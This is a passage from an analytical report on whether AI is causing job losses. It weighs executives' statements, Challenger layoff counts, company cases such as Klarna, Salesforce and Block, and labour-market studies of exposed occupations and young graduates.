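Amodei's June essay probably comes closest to a statement that could cost the speaker money. If AI permanently reduces the demand for human labour, he wants governments to tax AI companies or raise capital gains taxes to fund lasting income support, such as a universal basic income. He also proposed wage insurance for people whom AI pushes into worse-paid work. The taxes would fall on Anthropic and its shareholders, including him, and he proposed them as they were preparing to sell shares. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reports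 that in September he argued for slowing AI development to give safety research time. That argument wasn't about jobs, but it shows that he will say things in public that could cost the company sales.

As with his earlier token tax proposal, none of this costs Anthropic anything until governments act. Suppose a sincere believer is twice as likely to write such an essay as an insincere one, and the sincere believer's forecast is always correct. A reader who gave the forecast a 30% chance of being right would then raise that to about 46%. Since sincere people are often wrong, the actual increase is smaller.

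### Who gets heard on X

Executives don't fully control who their audience is, because other people decide what to pass on. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026) compared reactions to posts about AI and work from two groups of ten accounts between May 20 and 27, 2026. The "capital" group contained executives, investors and researchers who mostly post about AI's benefits, including Altman and Sundar Pichai of Google. The "labour" group contained mostly journalists and critics, including Cory Doctorow. Each like earned a post one point, each quotation one and a half, and each retweet two.

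Across 96 posts from these accounts, the average capital post scored 3.1 times as high as the average labour post. When Bose instead searched for posts by keyword, capital and labour posts did equally well. Combining the two methods and adding more posts from the accounts gave 763 posts and a ratio of 4.2. A similar comparison of 647 posts on Reddit found no difference.

Bose argues that larger followings don't explain the gap on X, because a ratio of 2.7 remains after adjusting for them. However, the adjustment removes very little, because it divides each score by the logarithm of the follower count. The capital accounts had 9.3 times as many followers on average, but the logarithm of their count is only about 17% larger. Dividing by the follower counts themselves would reverse the result, giving the labour side about three times as much reaction per follower. A regression that controls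 for followers also left the gap just short of statistical significance.

The 96 posts probably came from very few accounts. The labour group's average following, 725,000, exactly matches the following of one journalist, Trung Phan, and the capital group's average is higher than the following of any account on its list except Pichai's. About a fifth of the posts were retweets of other people's posts. Altman's Sydney interview also took place that week and may have drawn unusual attention to him.

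Even if the result were sound, it would bear only indirectly on the job-loss statements, because Bose's capital posts are optimistic about opportunity and productivity. Nobody can tell from them whether Altman's warnings or his reassurances spread more widely.

### What can be inferred about motive

Amodei's warnings are hard to explain as preparation for the listing, since he repeated them before, during and after it. Altman's 2025 warnings and 2026 reassurance both reached bankers who were current or potential customers, so a difference in audience doesn't explain why his message changed. The explanation is something that changed over time, and the possible causes are the planned listing, public hostility and the absence of the predicted job losses. All three arose at about the same time, so his change of mind doesn't show which one mattered.

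The date and venue of a statement are better evidence of whom the speaker had reason to please than of whether the speaker was sincere. A stronger test of sincerity will come when OpenAI lists its shares, which it now expects to do in 2027. If Altman resumes warning about entry-level jobs soon afterwards without a change in the employment data, the listing will look like the better explanation for his calm. If his tone changes only when the data change, it will seem more likely that he is forecasting honestly.

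## Layoffs attributed to AI: the counts and the companies

Since 2023, some employers have cited AI as a reason for job cuts. Most news stories about these cuts take their numbers from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago outplacement firm, which employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs.

### How Challenger counts job cuts

Each month Challenger adds up the job cuts US employers have announced and sorts them by the reason each employer gave. AI first appeared among the reasons in 2023. The firm works from the mass-layoff notices that companies file with state labour departments, according to CME Group (2026), a financial exchange operator. It evidently also counts companies' own announcements, since its November 2026 report covers a plan that runs to 2030 and state notices usually look only a couple of months ahead.

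The November 2025 figures below come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025), and the May 2026 figures come from CME Group. The later AI counts come from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), and the totals come from Challenger's own summary by Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*.

| Period | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI's share |
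|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 71,321 | 6,280 | 9% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

AI's share of the year's announced job cuts rose to 21%, from 5% in 2025. Employers attributed 2.6 times as many cuts to AI, but the share also rose because they announced 41% fewer cuts overall. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been 12%. More than half of the fall in total cuts came from government, where announced cuts dropped by 92%, to 23,794, after the mass dismissals of federal workers in 2025.

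Some of the increase may also come from companies relabeling cuts. Technology companies, which cited AI more than others for most of the year, announced about 25,000 more cuts than in the same months of 2025, while cuts attributed to AI across all industries rose by about 88,000. Other industries may account for the difference, but some technology companies probably blamed AI for cuts they would have called restructuring a year earlier.

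The number of job cuts attributed to AI varies widely from month to month. May and November accounted for 42% of the year's total, while August, September and October together had fewer than 10,000 cuts. Fortune (2025) describes Challenger's data as known to be volatile, and the AI series is especially volatile because it depends on a few large announcements.

Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said of November's layoffs that AI was "back in a big way" and that consumer-product makers and insurers were now citing it along with technology companies. Human Resources Director gives two examples, the household-goods maker Procter & Gamble (P&G) and the insurer Allstate. Consumer-product companies and insurers announced 22,518 cuts, not much more than the month's whole AI count. Ohio, P&G's home state, led the country with 15,790 announced cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier. P&G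 and Allstate therefore probably supplied most of November's AI count, so it is weak evidence that AI layoffs have spread beyond technology.

### What the count leaves out

Federal law generally requires layoff notices only from employers with at least 100 staff, and only when about 50 or more people at one site lose their jobs. Small companies can dismiss people without any announcement, as can large ones that let only a few go at a time. Challenger also counts only US employers, so it misses two of the best-known cases, Klarna and Commonwealth Bank of Australia.

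Layoff counts also miss contractors who lose work to AI, because ending their assignments isn't a layoff. Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, announced that it would stop using human contractors for work that AI can handle, according to Rumage (2026) in *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?*

Posts that employers never refill probably matter more than the layoffs attributed to AI. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, told the *Financial Times* that she doesn't find the big layoff announcements credible, but she thinks AI is enabling much of the decline in hiring, because existing staff can do a bit more and "companies have got away with not hiring at the usual rate". The article, reprinted in the Irish Times (2026), also quotes Carl-Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute, who hasn't seen "any compelling evidence" that the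 companies announcing AI layoffs are automating much work. If Simon and Frey are right, Challenger's figures overstate AI's part in layoffs and omit its main effect on jobs.

Human Resources Director points out that some announced cuts never happen. Others take years, and CME Group warns that the count doesn't separate near-term cuts from later ones.

An employer that blames AI for layoffs can mean that the software now does the work, that managers expect it to, or that the company needs the salaries to pay for AI. Layoffs made for the last reason don't show that AI can do the work of the people who were cut. Atlassian, a software company, gave that reason in March 2026, when it said that cutting 1,600 roles would "self-fund further investment in AI". Meta's 1,000 cuts in January came from the division that builds virtual worlds, as it moved money to AI devices. Oracle has cut 21,000 jobs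 this year because of its increased investment in AI. More than one reason can apply at the same company, since a former Oracle strategist told the *Financial Times* that managers had pressed staff to use AI and that the staff were training their own replacement.

### Cutting jobs before the software works

The most quoted evidence that employers cut jobs in anticipation of AI is a survey of 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries and 32 industries. In it, 60% said they had reduced headcount for this reason, while only 2% said they had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan ran the survey for their advisory firm, the Return on AI Institute. Scaled Agile, a management-training company that works with the institute, announced the full report in a press release on March 17, 2026, headlined *Thirty Times More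 Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value*.

"Thirty times" is 60 divided by 2, but the 60% covers reductions of any size, while the 2% covers only large ones. An executive who dismissed five people because a chatbot had taken over their work belongs in neither group. Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* quotes the report as referring to "actual or planned headcount reductions", so the 60% may also include some cuts that hadn't happened yet. And 2% of 1,006 is about 20 people, too few to support a precise ratio.

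The figures also changed slightly in retelling. Rumage, writing two weeks before the press release, reports that another 29% were hiring fewer people than normal. Adding these to the 60% gives 89%, which is probably the source of the press release's claim that nearly 90% had "reduced or frozen hiring". Readers could easily take that to mean that nearly all had only slowed hiring, when most said they had cut jobs.

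Even so, far more executives reported cutting early than reported large cuts based on working software, and the definitions probably can't explain the whole gap. The survey also found that 90% of organisations were getting a great deal or a moderate amount of value from AI, so most of those that benefited did so without large cuts. Scaled Agile sells training, so it has some interest in the results. It calls measuring AI's value the biggest difference between companies that get a lot from AI and those that don't, but it also recommends training staff and leaders.

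Gartner, a research and advisory firm, surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Of those who had piloted AI or autonomous technology, 80% reported workforce reductions, whether or not the technology was paying off (Fortune, 2026). If successful automation had caused the cuts, companies with good returns should have cut more often than the others. Helen Poitevin, the Gartner analyst who worked on the study, said that companies seeking value only through smaller headcounts would probably see limited returns.

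Other surveys give much lower figures. Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) reports a KPMG survey in which 9% of chief executives of large US companies planned to cut jobs in 2026 because of AI, while 55% expected to hire more because of it. Nearly 90% of the thousands of executives in a National Bureau of Economic Research study said AI had not affected employment at their companies over three years. Chief Executive's *C-Suite Survey Finds AI Already Cutting Jobs At One-Third Of Companies* (2026) gives a figure in between.

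Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions. An executive who froze hiring last year because of what AI might do could truthfully tell one interviewer that the company cut back in anticipation of AI and another that AI has had no effect on employment so far. The samples also differ, which matters because very large companies can have layoffs somewhere at almost any time.

The consulting firm McKinsey has the most useful comparison because it asked about expectations and then about results. In the summer of 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount over the next year. A year later, only 14% reported a reduction, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026). Now 39% expect one in the coming year. If they overestimate by the same proportion as last year's respondents, about 17% will see one, which is still more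 than 14%. But AI agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so last year's error may not be a good guide to this year's.

John Graham, who co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a survey of corporate executives, thinks the productivity gains that executives perceive are more wish than fact. He told Fortune (2026) that companies have invested in AI and can see what they hope to do with it, but the results aren't "really showing up yet in revenue".

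Employers who cut jobs too early sometimes rehire. The outplacement firm Careerminds asked employers about their AI-related layoffs. Nearly a third had rehired for 25% to 50% of the roles they cut, and another 35.6% had rehired for more than half, according to Human Resources Director. Even at the bottom of those ranges, and with no rehiring by the other employers, the average employer would have rehired for about a quarter of the roles it cut. Some managers said the tools had needed more human insight than they expected. The firm's respondents may not represent employers in general, and the figures don't show whether the same people came back or what they were paid.

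### Blaming AI for other cuts

In a February 2026 interview with CNBC-TV18 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Sam Altman said, "There's some AI washing where people are blaming AI for layoffs" that they would have made anyway (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*). He added that AI really was displacing some jobs, that he didn't know the proportions, and that he expected the effect to become "palpable" in the next few years.

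An AI vendor gains little with employers by admitting that some well-known examples of automation are false, so Altman's remark is better evidence than a boast would have been. But it also helped OpenAI by shifting the blame for some unpopular layoffs from AI to the companies making them. Altman gave no examples, and his remark doesn't show how often companies falsely blame AI for layoffs.

Fortune (2026) reports that at a January 2026 discussion about how to explain possible job cuts, one attendee said, "I'd rather focus on AI than falling demand", because citing AI makes a company look forward-thinking. Rumage cites a Resume.org survey in which nearly 60% of US hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining cuts or reduced hiring because people view it more favourably than money problems. Only 9% said AI had fully replaced certain roles, while 45% said it had partly reduced the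 need for new hires.

Peter Cohan, who teaches management at Babson College, calls AI "the least bad reason companies can use" for layoffs. He argues that a company that blames tariffs risks an attack from the Trump administration, and that if it blames weak sales, investors may sell its shares. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, thinks companies use AI to explain drops in margins and revenue caused by their own poor response to cautious consumers and geopolitical tension. Manish Jain of Info-Tech Research Group points to technology companies that hired too many people during and after the pandemic and now have a respectable reason to let them go.

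In the *Financial Times* analysis, fewer than half of AI-related job-cut announcements lifted the share price the next day, so if companies cite AI to please shareholders, it often fails. Executives may also describe the same cuts differently when a false answer could have legal consequences. *Wired* found that none of 160 companies filing layoff notices in New York had ticked the box for automation, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, which cite AI elsewhere.

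The research firm Forrester uses the term "AI washing" more broadly than Altman, to include cuts that a company makes for financial reasons and attributes to AI it hasn't yet put to use. The definition in *'AI-washing' and 'forever layoffs'* (Zillman, 2026) also includes cuts made in premature anticipation of AI's benefits. This report uses "anticipatory layoffs" for cuts made by executives who sincerely believe that AI will soon do the work, though they may be mistaken. These differ from layoffs that a company blames on AI when the real cause is a loss of customers, but the two are often hard to tell apart from outside.

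### Klarna: 700 agents' worth of work

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant it had built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats in its first month, which Klarna said was the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna estimated that number from the volume of chats and had not dismissed 700 people. Outside contractors employed most of its customer-service agents, so they bore much of the reduction in agents.

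Klarna's own staff also shrank, from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 at the end of 2024. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, gave AI much of the credit and later boasted that "we can do much more with less", according to Axios. Most of the decline came from a hiring freeze, in which Klarna didn't replace people who left. But the company had already laid off about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, when its valuation was collapsing, six months before ChatGPT came out.

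In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. He said the company would hire people again so that customers could always reach a human. Klarna began with a small trial of remote workers on flexible hours.

Klarna kept the assistant, although critics often describe the episode as AI failing and the workers coming back. In late 2025 the company raised its estimate of the assistant's work to the equivalent of more than 800 agents. Rumage puts the total reduction in Klarna's workforce at 40% and reports that the company expects to shrink by another third by 2030. The AI seems to handle a large share of the simple chats, but Klarna was wrong to think it could do without people for the rest. The 700 figure didn't show this because it measured only the volume of chats.

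### Commonwealth Bank: 45 jobs and a voice bot

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the matter to Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission. The union said calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

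The bank's figure of 2,000 calls a week didn't obviously justify cutting 45 jobs. An employee who takes 30 calls a day handles 150 a week, so 2,000 calls would occupy about 13 people. The bot would replace 45 only if the calls were very long or the staff also did a lot of other work.

In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It acknowledged that it hadn't considered everything it should have and that the roles were not redundant. The affected staff could keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave. The bank announced its partnership with OpenAI the same month.

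The case involved a tiny share of the bank's nearly 50,000 employees, and the bot may well have taken some calls. But an outsider had the information and legal standing to challenge the bank's stated reason, which was discredited within weeks. Most employees of American companies that blame AI for layoffs have neither, so nobody knows how many of those claims would hold up if challenged.

### Salesforce: from 9,000 support staff to 5,000

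Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said on a podcast in August 2025 that the company had reduced its customer-support staff by about 44%, from 9,000 to about 5,000, after AI agents began handling conversations, CFO Dive reports. He said he needed "less heads". Salesforce sells these agents under the name Agentforce, so his statement directly promotes its product, though that doesn't make the number false.

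Headlines saying that 4,000 people at Salesforce lost their jobs to AI went further than the evidence. Salesforce said at the time that it no longer needed to refill support-engineer posts when people left, and that it had moved hundreds of employees to other departments. People Matters also mentions the transfers and gives the company's figures for Agentforce, 2.6 million customer conversations with 63% resolved. If "hundreds" means fewer than a thousand, more than 3,000 posts went through layoffs or by people leaving. Both count as displacement if AI now does the work, but only layoffs force people out of their jobs.

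The 63% resolution rate isn't enough to check Benioff's claim either. The AI failed to resolve about 960,000 of those conversations, and some of those customers presumably went on to a person. Some of the resolved conversations probably answered questions that customers would once have looked up on the website, so they took no work from employees. Estimating how many jobs the AI replaced would require the number of cases that reached support staff before and after its introduction, and how long each took.

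Others now cite Benioff's remark as evidence. *The AI Layoff Trap*, an economic model of competitive automation by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), cites Salesforce as having replaced 4,000 support agents with AI. Kate Leggett, a Forrester analyst, told the *Financial Times* that the same cuts were an example of AI already affecting customer service. She also said that boards see customer service as a cost and increasingly order managers to automate large parts of it. Her claim about boards is independent evidence, but her example comes from a vendor describing its own product.

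Benioff has since said that AI won't kill entry-level jobs and that he is hiring 1,000 new graduates. Salesforce could be cutting support engineers while hiring new graduates, since the two groups do different work.

### Block: 4,000 jobs and a forecast with a deadline

Jack Dorsey gave the clearest explanation of the four for cutting more than 4,000 of Block's roughly 10,000 jobs in February 2026. "A significantly smaller team, using the tools we're building, can do more", he wrote, and do it better. He did not mention a particular system taking over particular work, such as Klarna's chats or the bank's calls. Outsiders therefore have nothing specific to check, and the cuts could have been a response to what AI already did at Block, what Dorsey expected it to do, or something else.

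Block's hiring history suggests that overhiring explains at least part of the cuts. The company had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019, nearly 13,000 at the end of 2023, and about 6,000 after the 2026 cuts. Dorsey conceded that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic, though he said it had corrected this in 2024. When Block cut 931 jobs in March 2025, he told staff that the company wasn't trying to replace people with AI, but eleven months later he gave AI as the main reason for the new cuts.

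He may have been right both times. Coding agents improved a lot in those eleven months, and Block is a software company, where AI should have its effect first. But a company that has cut jobs repeatedly since 2024 probably also had other reasons for the latest round.

Dorsey also predicted that "within the next year, the majority of companies will reach the same conclusion", according to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. His prediction has a deadline, the end of February 2027, while most job-loss statements have none. The survey figures so far are far below a majority. KPMG's 9% comes from plans made before most chief executives could have followed him, but McKinsey's 14% comes from answers given in the summer of 2026. Unless a great many companies act this winter, he will have been wrong about the speed, even if he was right about Block.

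### From claiming AI to denying it

In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff he expected efficiency gains from AI to reduce the corporate workforce. The company cut 14,000 jobs that October and another 16,000 in January 2026. After the October round, Jassy said the cuts were "not really AI-driven, not right now at least", and blamed the company's culture and the layers of management added during years of rapid growth. His forecast may still come true, but by his own account it does not explain the October cuts.

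In 2026 more companies began by denying that AI was replacing the workers they laid off. An Etsy spokesperson told Axios that the company had deliberately worded its August denial to acknowledge that AI was still changing the skills it needed. Patreon, which lets fans pay artists and writers, cut 20% of its staff. Its chief executive, Jack Conte, said the cuts didn't reflect a belief that AI could replace humans, but that AI had "fundamentally transformed" how Patreon operates. Microsoft's head of personnel, Amy Coleman, followed the same pattern in her denial about the company's July cuts.

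These statements are as hard to verify as Block's. If AI lets nine people do the work of ten, the company can truthfully say that AI replaced nobody and still need one fewer person. People can also lose their jobs when software changes the skills a company wants. If an employer dismisses a designer and hires someone who works with AI tools, AI is the reason for the dismissal even though another human took the job.

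Companies now have reasons to avoid citing AI when they explain layoffs. Andy Challenger told Axios that a reputation for "working hard to replace employees with software" can taint a company. Communications advisers warn against combining layoffs with a celebration of AI because it puts off recruits and the remaining staff, and the company needs those staff to adopt the tools. Microsoft has a particular reason to be careful because it sells AI to employers whose own workers read about Microsoft's layoffs. But by denying that AI caused its layoffs, Microsoft also gives up a chance to advertise its AI, which makes its denial somewhat more believable than Etsy's.

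Procter & Gamble's plan presents a different difficulty because AI can be one cause among several. In November 2026 the company said it would cut its product-supply workforce, which makes and ships its goods, by 20% to 30% by 2030. Blumenfeld's summary for Challenger mentions the plan without giving a reason. Human Resources Director reports that P&G named AI among the reasons, and CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) attributes the reduction to automation. Factories were replacing workers with machines long before language models existed, and robots that stack boxes might well have replaced some of these workers by 2030 anyway. Attributing all the cuts to AI would therefore overstate its role, though some may result from software that plans production or inspects goods.

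P&G may also need few layoffs to reach its target. If 5% of those workers retire or resign each year and the company replaces none of them, that group will be about 19% smaller after four years. Challenger would still have recorded the reduction as job cuts announced in November 2026.

The trend in the AI count is hard to read because the balance between employers' motives to exaggerate and to deny AI's role can shift from year to year. Suppose AI causes 100 layoffs in one year, and employers admit all of them but also falsely blame AI for 100 others. The count is 200. The next year AI causes 200 layoffs, but employers have become nervous about naming AI, so they admit only half and falsely blame it for just 20 others. The count falls to 120 while the real number doubles. The count can also rise while the real number falls if blaming AI becomes fashionable, as it seems to have done in early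 2026, when AI became the most common reason employers gave for layoffs.

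## What employment data show

Layoff announcements record the reasons employers choose to give. Economists can avoid relying on those reasons by using data on employment, hiring and claims for unemployment benefits. These data don't show whether AI caused a change, so most economists compare occupations with high and low exposure to AI. If AI is displacing people, employment should fall in the exposed occupations relative to the rest. This comparison works only if nothing else affected the exposed occupations differently at the same time, and most of the disagreement between studies is about whether anything else did.

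### The whole job market

US unemployment was 4.2% in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). That was about the same as in May 2025, when Amodei gave Axios his forecast. Employers added only 29,000 jobs in September 2026, so the job market was weak, but they weren't shedding workers on a large scale.

The Yale Budget Lab tracks the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation. If AI eliminated half the jobs in occupations that employed 8% of workers, about 4% of all workers would have to change occupations or stop working, and the mix would change visibly. In an article for Brookings, a think tank, the researchers described their first results, which covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They had expected large-scale automation to shrink the occupations most at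 risk, but found a broadly stable market. The lab's update of October 14, 2026 again found no clear sign of an effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

The main weakness of this method is that it can't detect damage to a small group. It also can't detect a change that affects all occupations equally, since their shares would stay the same.

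Unemployment rates show a similar pattern. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), divides workers into fifths by exposure to AI. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. If AI were the main cause of rising unemployment, the most exposed fifth should have had the larger increase. However, the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind these figures, classifies unemployed people by their last job, so the comparison leaves out graduates who have never had one.

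Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory reached much the same conclusion in March 2026. They measured exposure based partly on how people use Claude, giving more weight to work-related use and to tasks that users hand over completely. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but "suggestive evidence" that employers have slowed their hiring of younger workers in exposed occupations. Both findings suit Anthropic, since the first reassures the public and the second advertises its product. They also found that people use AI for only a fraction of what it could do, which is useful for the company to tell investors. The result deserves some trust mainly because researchers with no stake in Anthropic have found the same pattern.

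California's records of new claims for unemployment insurance are a more direct measure of job loss. Using these records, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, found no statewide surge in claims from occupations exposed to AI between ChatGPT's release and May 2026. Claims did rise, and stayed high, among college-educated workers in exposed jobs, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries. By one of the tracker's two exposure measures, claims from highly exposed workers averaged about 49,900 a month in the three months to September, down 4.4% from the previous three-month average. The Bay Area's technology companies had also hired most heavily during the pandemic, so both AI and layoffs following that hiring are plausible causes of the regional rise. The records also miss graduates who have never found a job, because unemployment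 insurance pays people who have lost one.

### Employers and workers who use AI

An office where most jobs are highly exposed to AI may not use it at all, so some researchers compare people or companies that have adopted AI with those that haven't.

The Danish economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to government registers, which record everyone's employer, hours and pay. They compared workers whose employers had adopted AI chatbots with similar workers elsewhere. According to SIEPR's summary, AI changed which tasks people did and how they spent their time, but not their employment, hours or earnings. An early version of the study ruled out average effects on earnings and hours larger than 1%. Because it uses register data, this is probably the most precise of the studies that found little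 effect, but it is also one of the oldest. It covers chatbots that answered questions, not the agents that companies began deploying later. Danish employers may also respond differently from American ones.

In the United States, employment grew by 10% in the two years after companies adopted enterprise AI, meaning versions sold to businesses, according to a June 2026 study of customers of Ramp. Ramp provides expense-management software and can see what its customers spend on AI. The growth came from the companies that spent the most on AI per employee. Growing companies have more money for new software and more reason to buy it, so expansion may have led to the AI spending, which weakens the study as evidence against displacement. Ramp's customers also lean toward technology companies and don't represent American business as a whole.

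In the Census Bureau's broader survey of firms, only 5% report that AI has had any effect on their employment, and as many report gains as losses.

### Workers aged 22 to 25

The best-known evidence of an effect comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, who organised the economists' warning of July 2026, and two Stanford colleagues. They use payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026.

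In the latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) rank occupations by exposure to AI and compare the top two fifths with the bottom three. For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. In the less exposed occupations, there were 110. Since 89 is 19% less than 110, they say that young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. They found no comparable gap among older workers.

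They also found no widespread displacement. Employment across all ages grew by about 6% in their sample, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The two findings are compatible because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them worked in exposed occupations. A 19% shortfall in that group comes to about one in a hundred jobs in the sample, so the Yale researchers could easily miss it.

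Brynjolfsson and his colleagues also compared occupations by type of AI use, using Anthropic's data on Claude conversations, which separate requests to do a task from requests for help with it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, and it fell more where they did so more. Where people mostly used Claude as an assistant, employment was flat or rising, and workers over 40 did slightly better. This is perhaps the study's most persuasive finding, because a general slump in office hiring wouldn't obviously vary with how people use a chatbot. But Claude's users may not resemble AI users in general, and Claude itself classified the conversations.

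The headline estimate was first 13% and then 16%, based on a statistical model that compared exposed and less exposed workers within the same firm. After the researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations, these estimates kept the same direction but became more sensitive to the details of the model. The researchers now emphasise a simpler comparison, which showed a gap of 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026.

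### Why slower hiring doesn't appear in layoff counts

The Stanford gap comes from hiring. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose exposed jobs has fallen at least as much as the rate for less exposed jobs. If employers were firing young people to replace them with AI, the rate for exposed jobs should have risen.

A company can shrink a group of employees considerably by hiring fewer replacements. Suppose it has 100 junior staff, 30% of whom leave or are promoted each year, and it normally hires 30 replacements. If it hires only 20 a year, it has 90 juniors after one year, 83 after two and 78 after three. It has dismissed nobody, so Challenger's count of job cuts would be zero unless the company published a target, as Procter & Gamble did. The people affected are the ten applicants a year who would otherwise have been hired, and neither they nor the company know who they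 are.

Researchers at several regional Federal Reserve banks have found the same pattern in data on job seekers. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, published by the Cleveland Fed in November, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment has risen more in occupations that are more exposed to AI, especially among young workers. People in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but are not losing jobs faster. This seems to conflict with the SIEPR figures on unemployment by exposure, most likely because the two analyses use different indexes to rank occupations.

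*Aggregate or Structural?*, a Richmond Fed brief by Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), measures how much AI exposure has contributed to the economy-wide fall in unemployed people's chances of finding work. Those chances have fallen most for people with stable work histories in highly exposed occupations. But less exposed workers account for about half of the total decline since mid-2023. AI probably explains much less than the other half, because exposed workers were also looking for jobs in a slow market. Borovičková and Macaluso call AI exposure important but not dominant.

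The length of job searches also reflects how hard it is to find work. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that the long-term unemployment rate has been stable since August 2025, but that in most age and education groups, people out of work for six months or more make up a larger share of the unemployed than before the pandemic. College graduates are still less likely than others to be among the long-term unemployed, although the difference is shrinking.

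### Graduates and vacancies

Any effect of AI on employment should appear first among new graduates, because nearly all of them need to be hired. Their unemployment rate was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) compares graduates by college major. Each major's exposure score is based on the jobs that its earlier graduates had taken, so that students' reactions to AI couldn't change the score. The version that the Census Bureau published in September estimates that initial employment among the most exposed graduates fell by 5 percentage points and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors. The weakness is that exposed majors have other things in common that could also have affected these results. Computer science graduates, for example, were looking for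 work while technology companies were cutting back.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu used Current Population Survey data from June, July and August 2026, when the new class was looking for work. They found that new graduates' unemployment had not risen significantly relative to previous summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively searching added nearly two percentage points to the rate but didn't change the result.

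Both studies could be right. An accounting graduate who takes a café job counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data but shows up as a fall in earnings in the Census paper. Fairlie and Wu also average over all graduates, nurses as well as programmers, and compare them with the four previous summers. If hiring had already slowed in 2023 and 2024, that baseline includes part of the effect. The CPS includes fairly few recent graduates each month, so a rise of a point or so could go undetected.

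They have a good reason, though, for treating 2026 as perhaps the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for it to affect graduates. They quote Marc Andreessen, who said that until December 2025 AI "was not actually good enough to do any of the jobs" that companies were cutting. If he is right, AI can't have done the work of the young people employers stopped hiring in 2023, although employers might have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do that work.

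*Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank concerned with workers' pay, also concludes that AI exposure doesn't seem to be causing graduates' difficulties. The share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen slightly in three years but remains lower than it was for people who graduated after the 2008 financial crisis. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes young workers' difficulties mostly to a general fall in job openings between April 2023 and December 2025, but finds that demand for AI-related jobs explains a meaningful share, particularly for new graduates.

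Evidence from job postings is mixed. Dodini and Smith, in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, used millions of online advertisements and concluded that generative AI is changing which workers Texas employers look for. Two-thirds of firms in a Texas business survey were using AI in May 2026, up from 40% two years earlier. Smith (2026), in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, adds that demand has fallen for jobs whose tasks AI can do more efficiently than people. But SIEPR cites Federal Reserve research that found no fall in postings at firms that adopted AI, and data from the job site Indeed showing that postings for software developers, who are among the workers most exposed to AI, grew faster than others over the past year. However, not every posting leads to a hire, and SIEPR's researchers note that AI makes advertisements so easy to write that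 employers may post more jobs they don't seriously mean to fill.

### AI or something else

Almost everyone agrees that hiring of young people has slowed in jobs exposed to AI. They disagree about why, and several other changes affected office work between 2020 and 2023.

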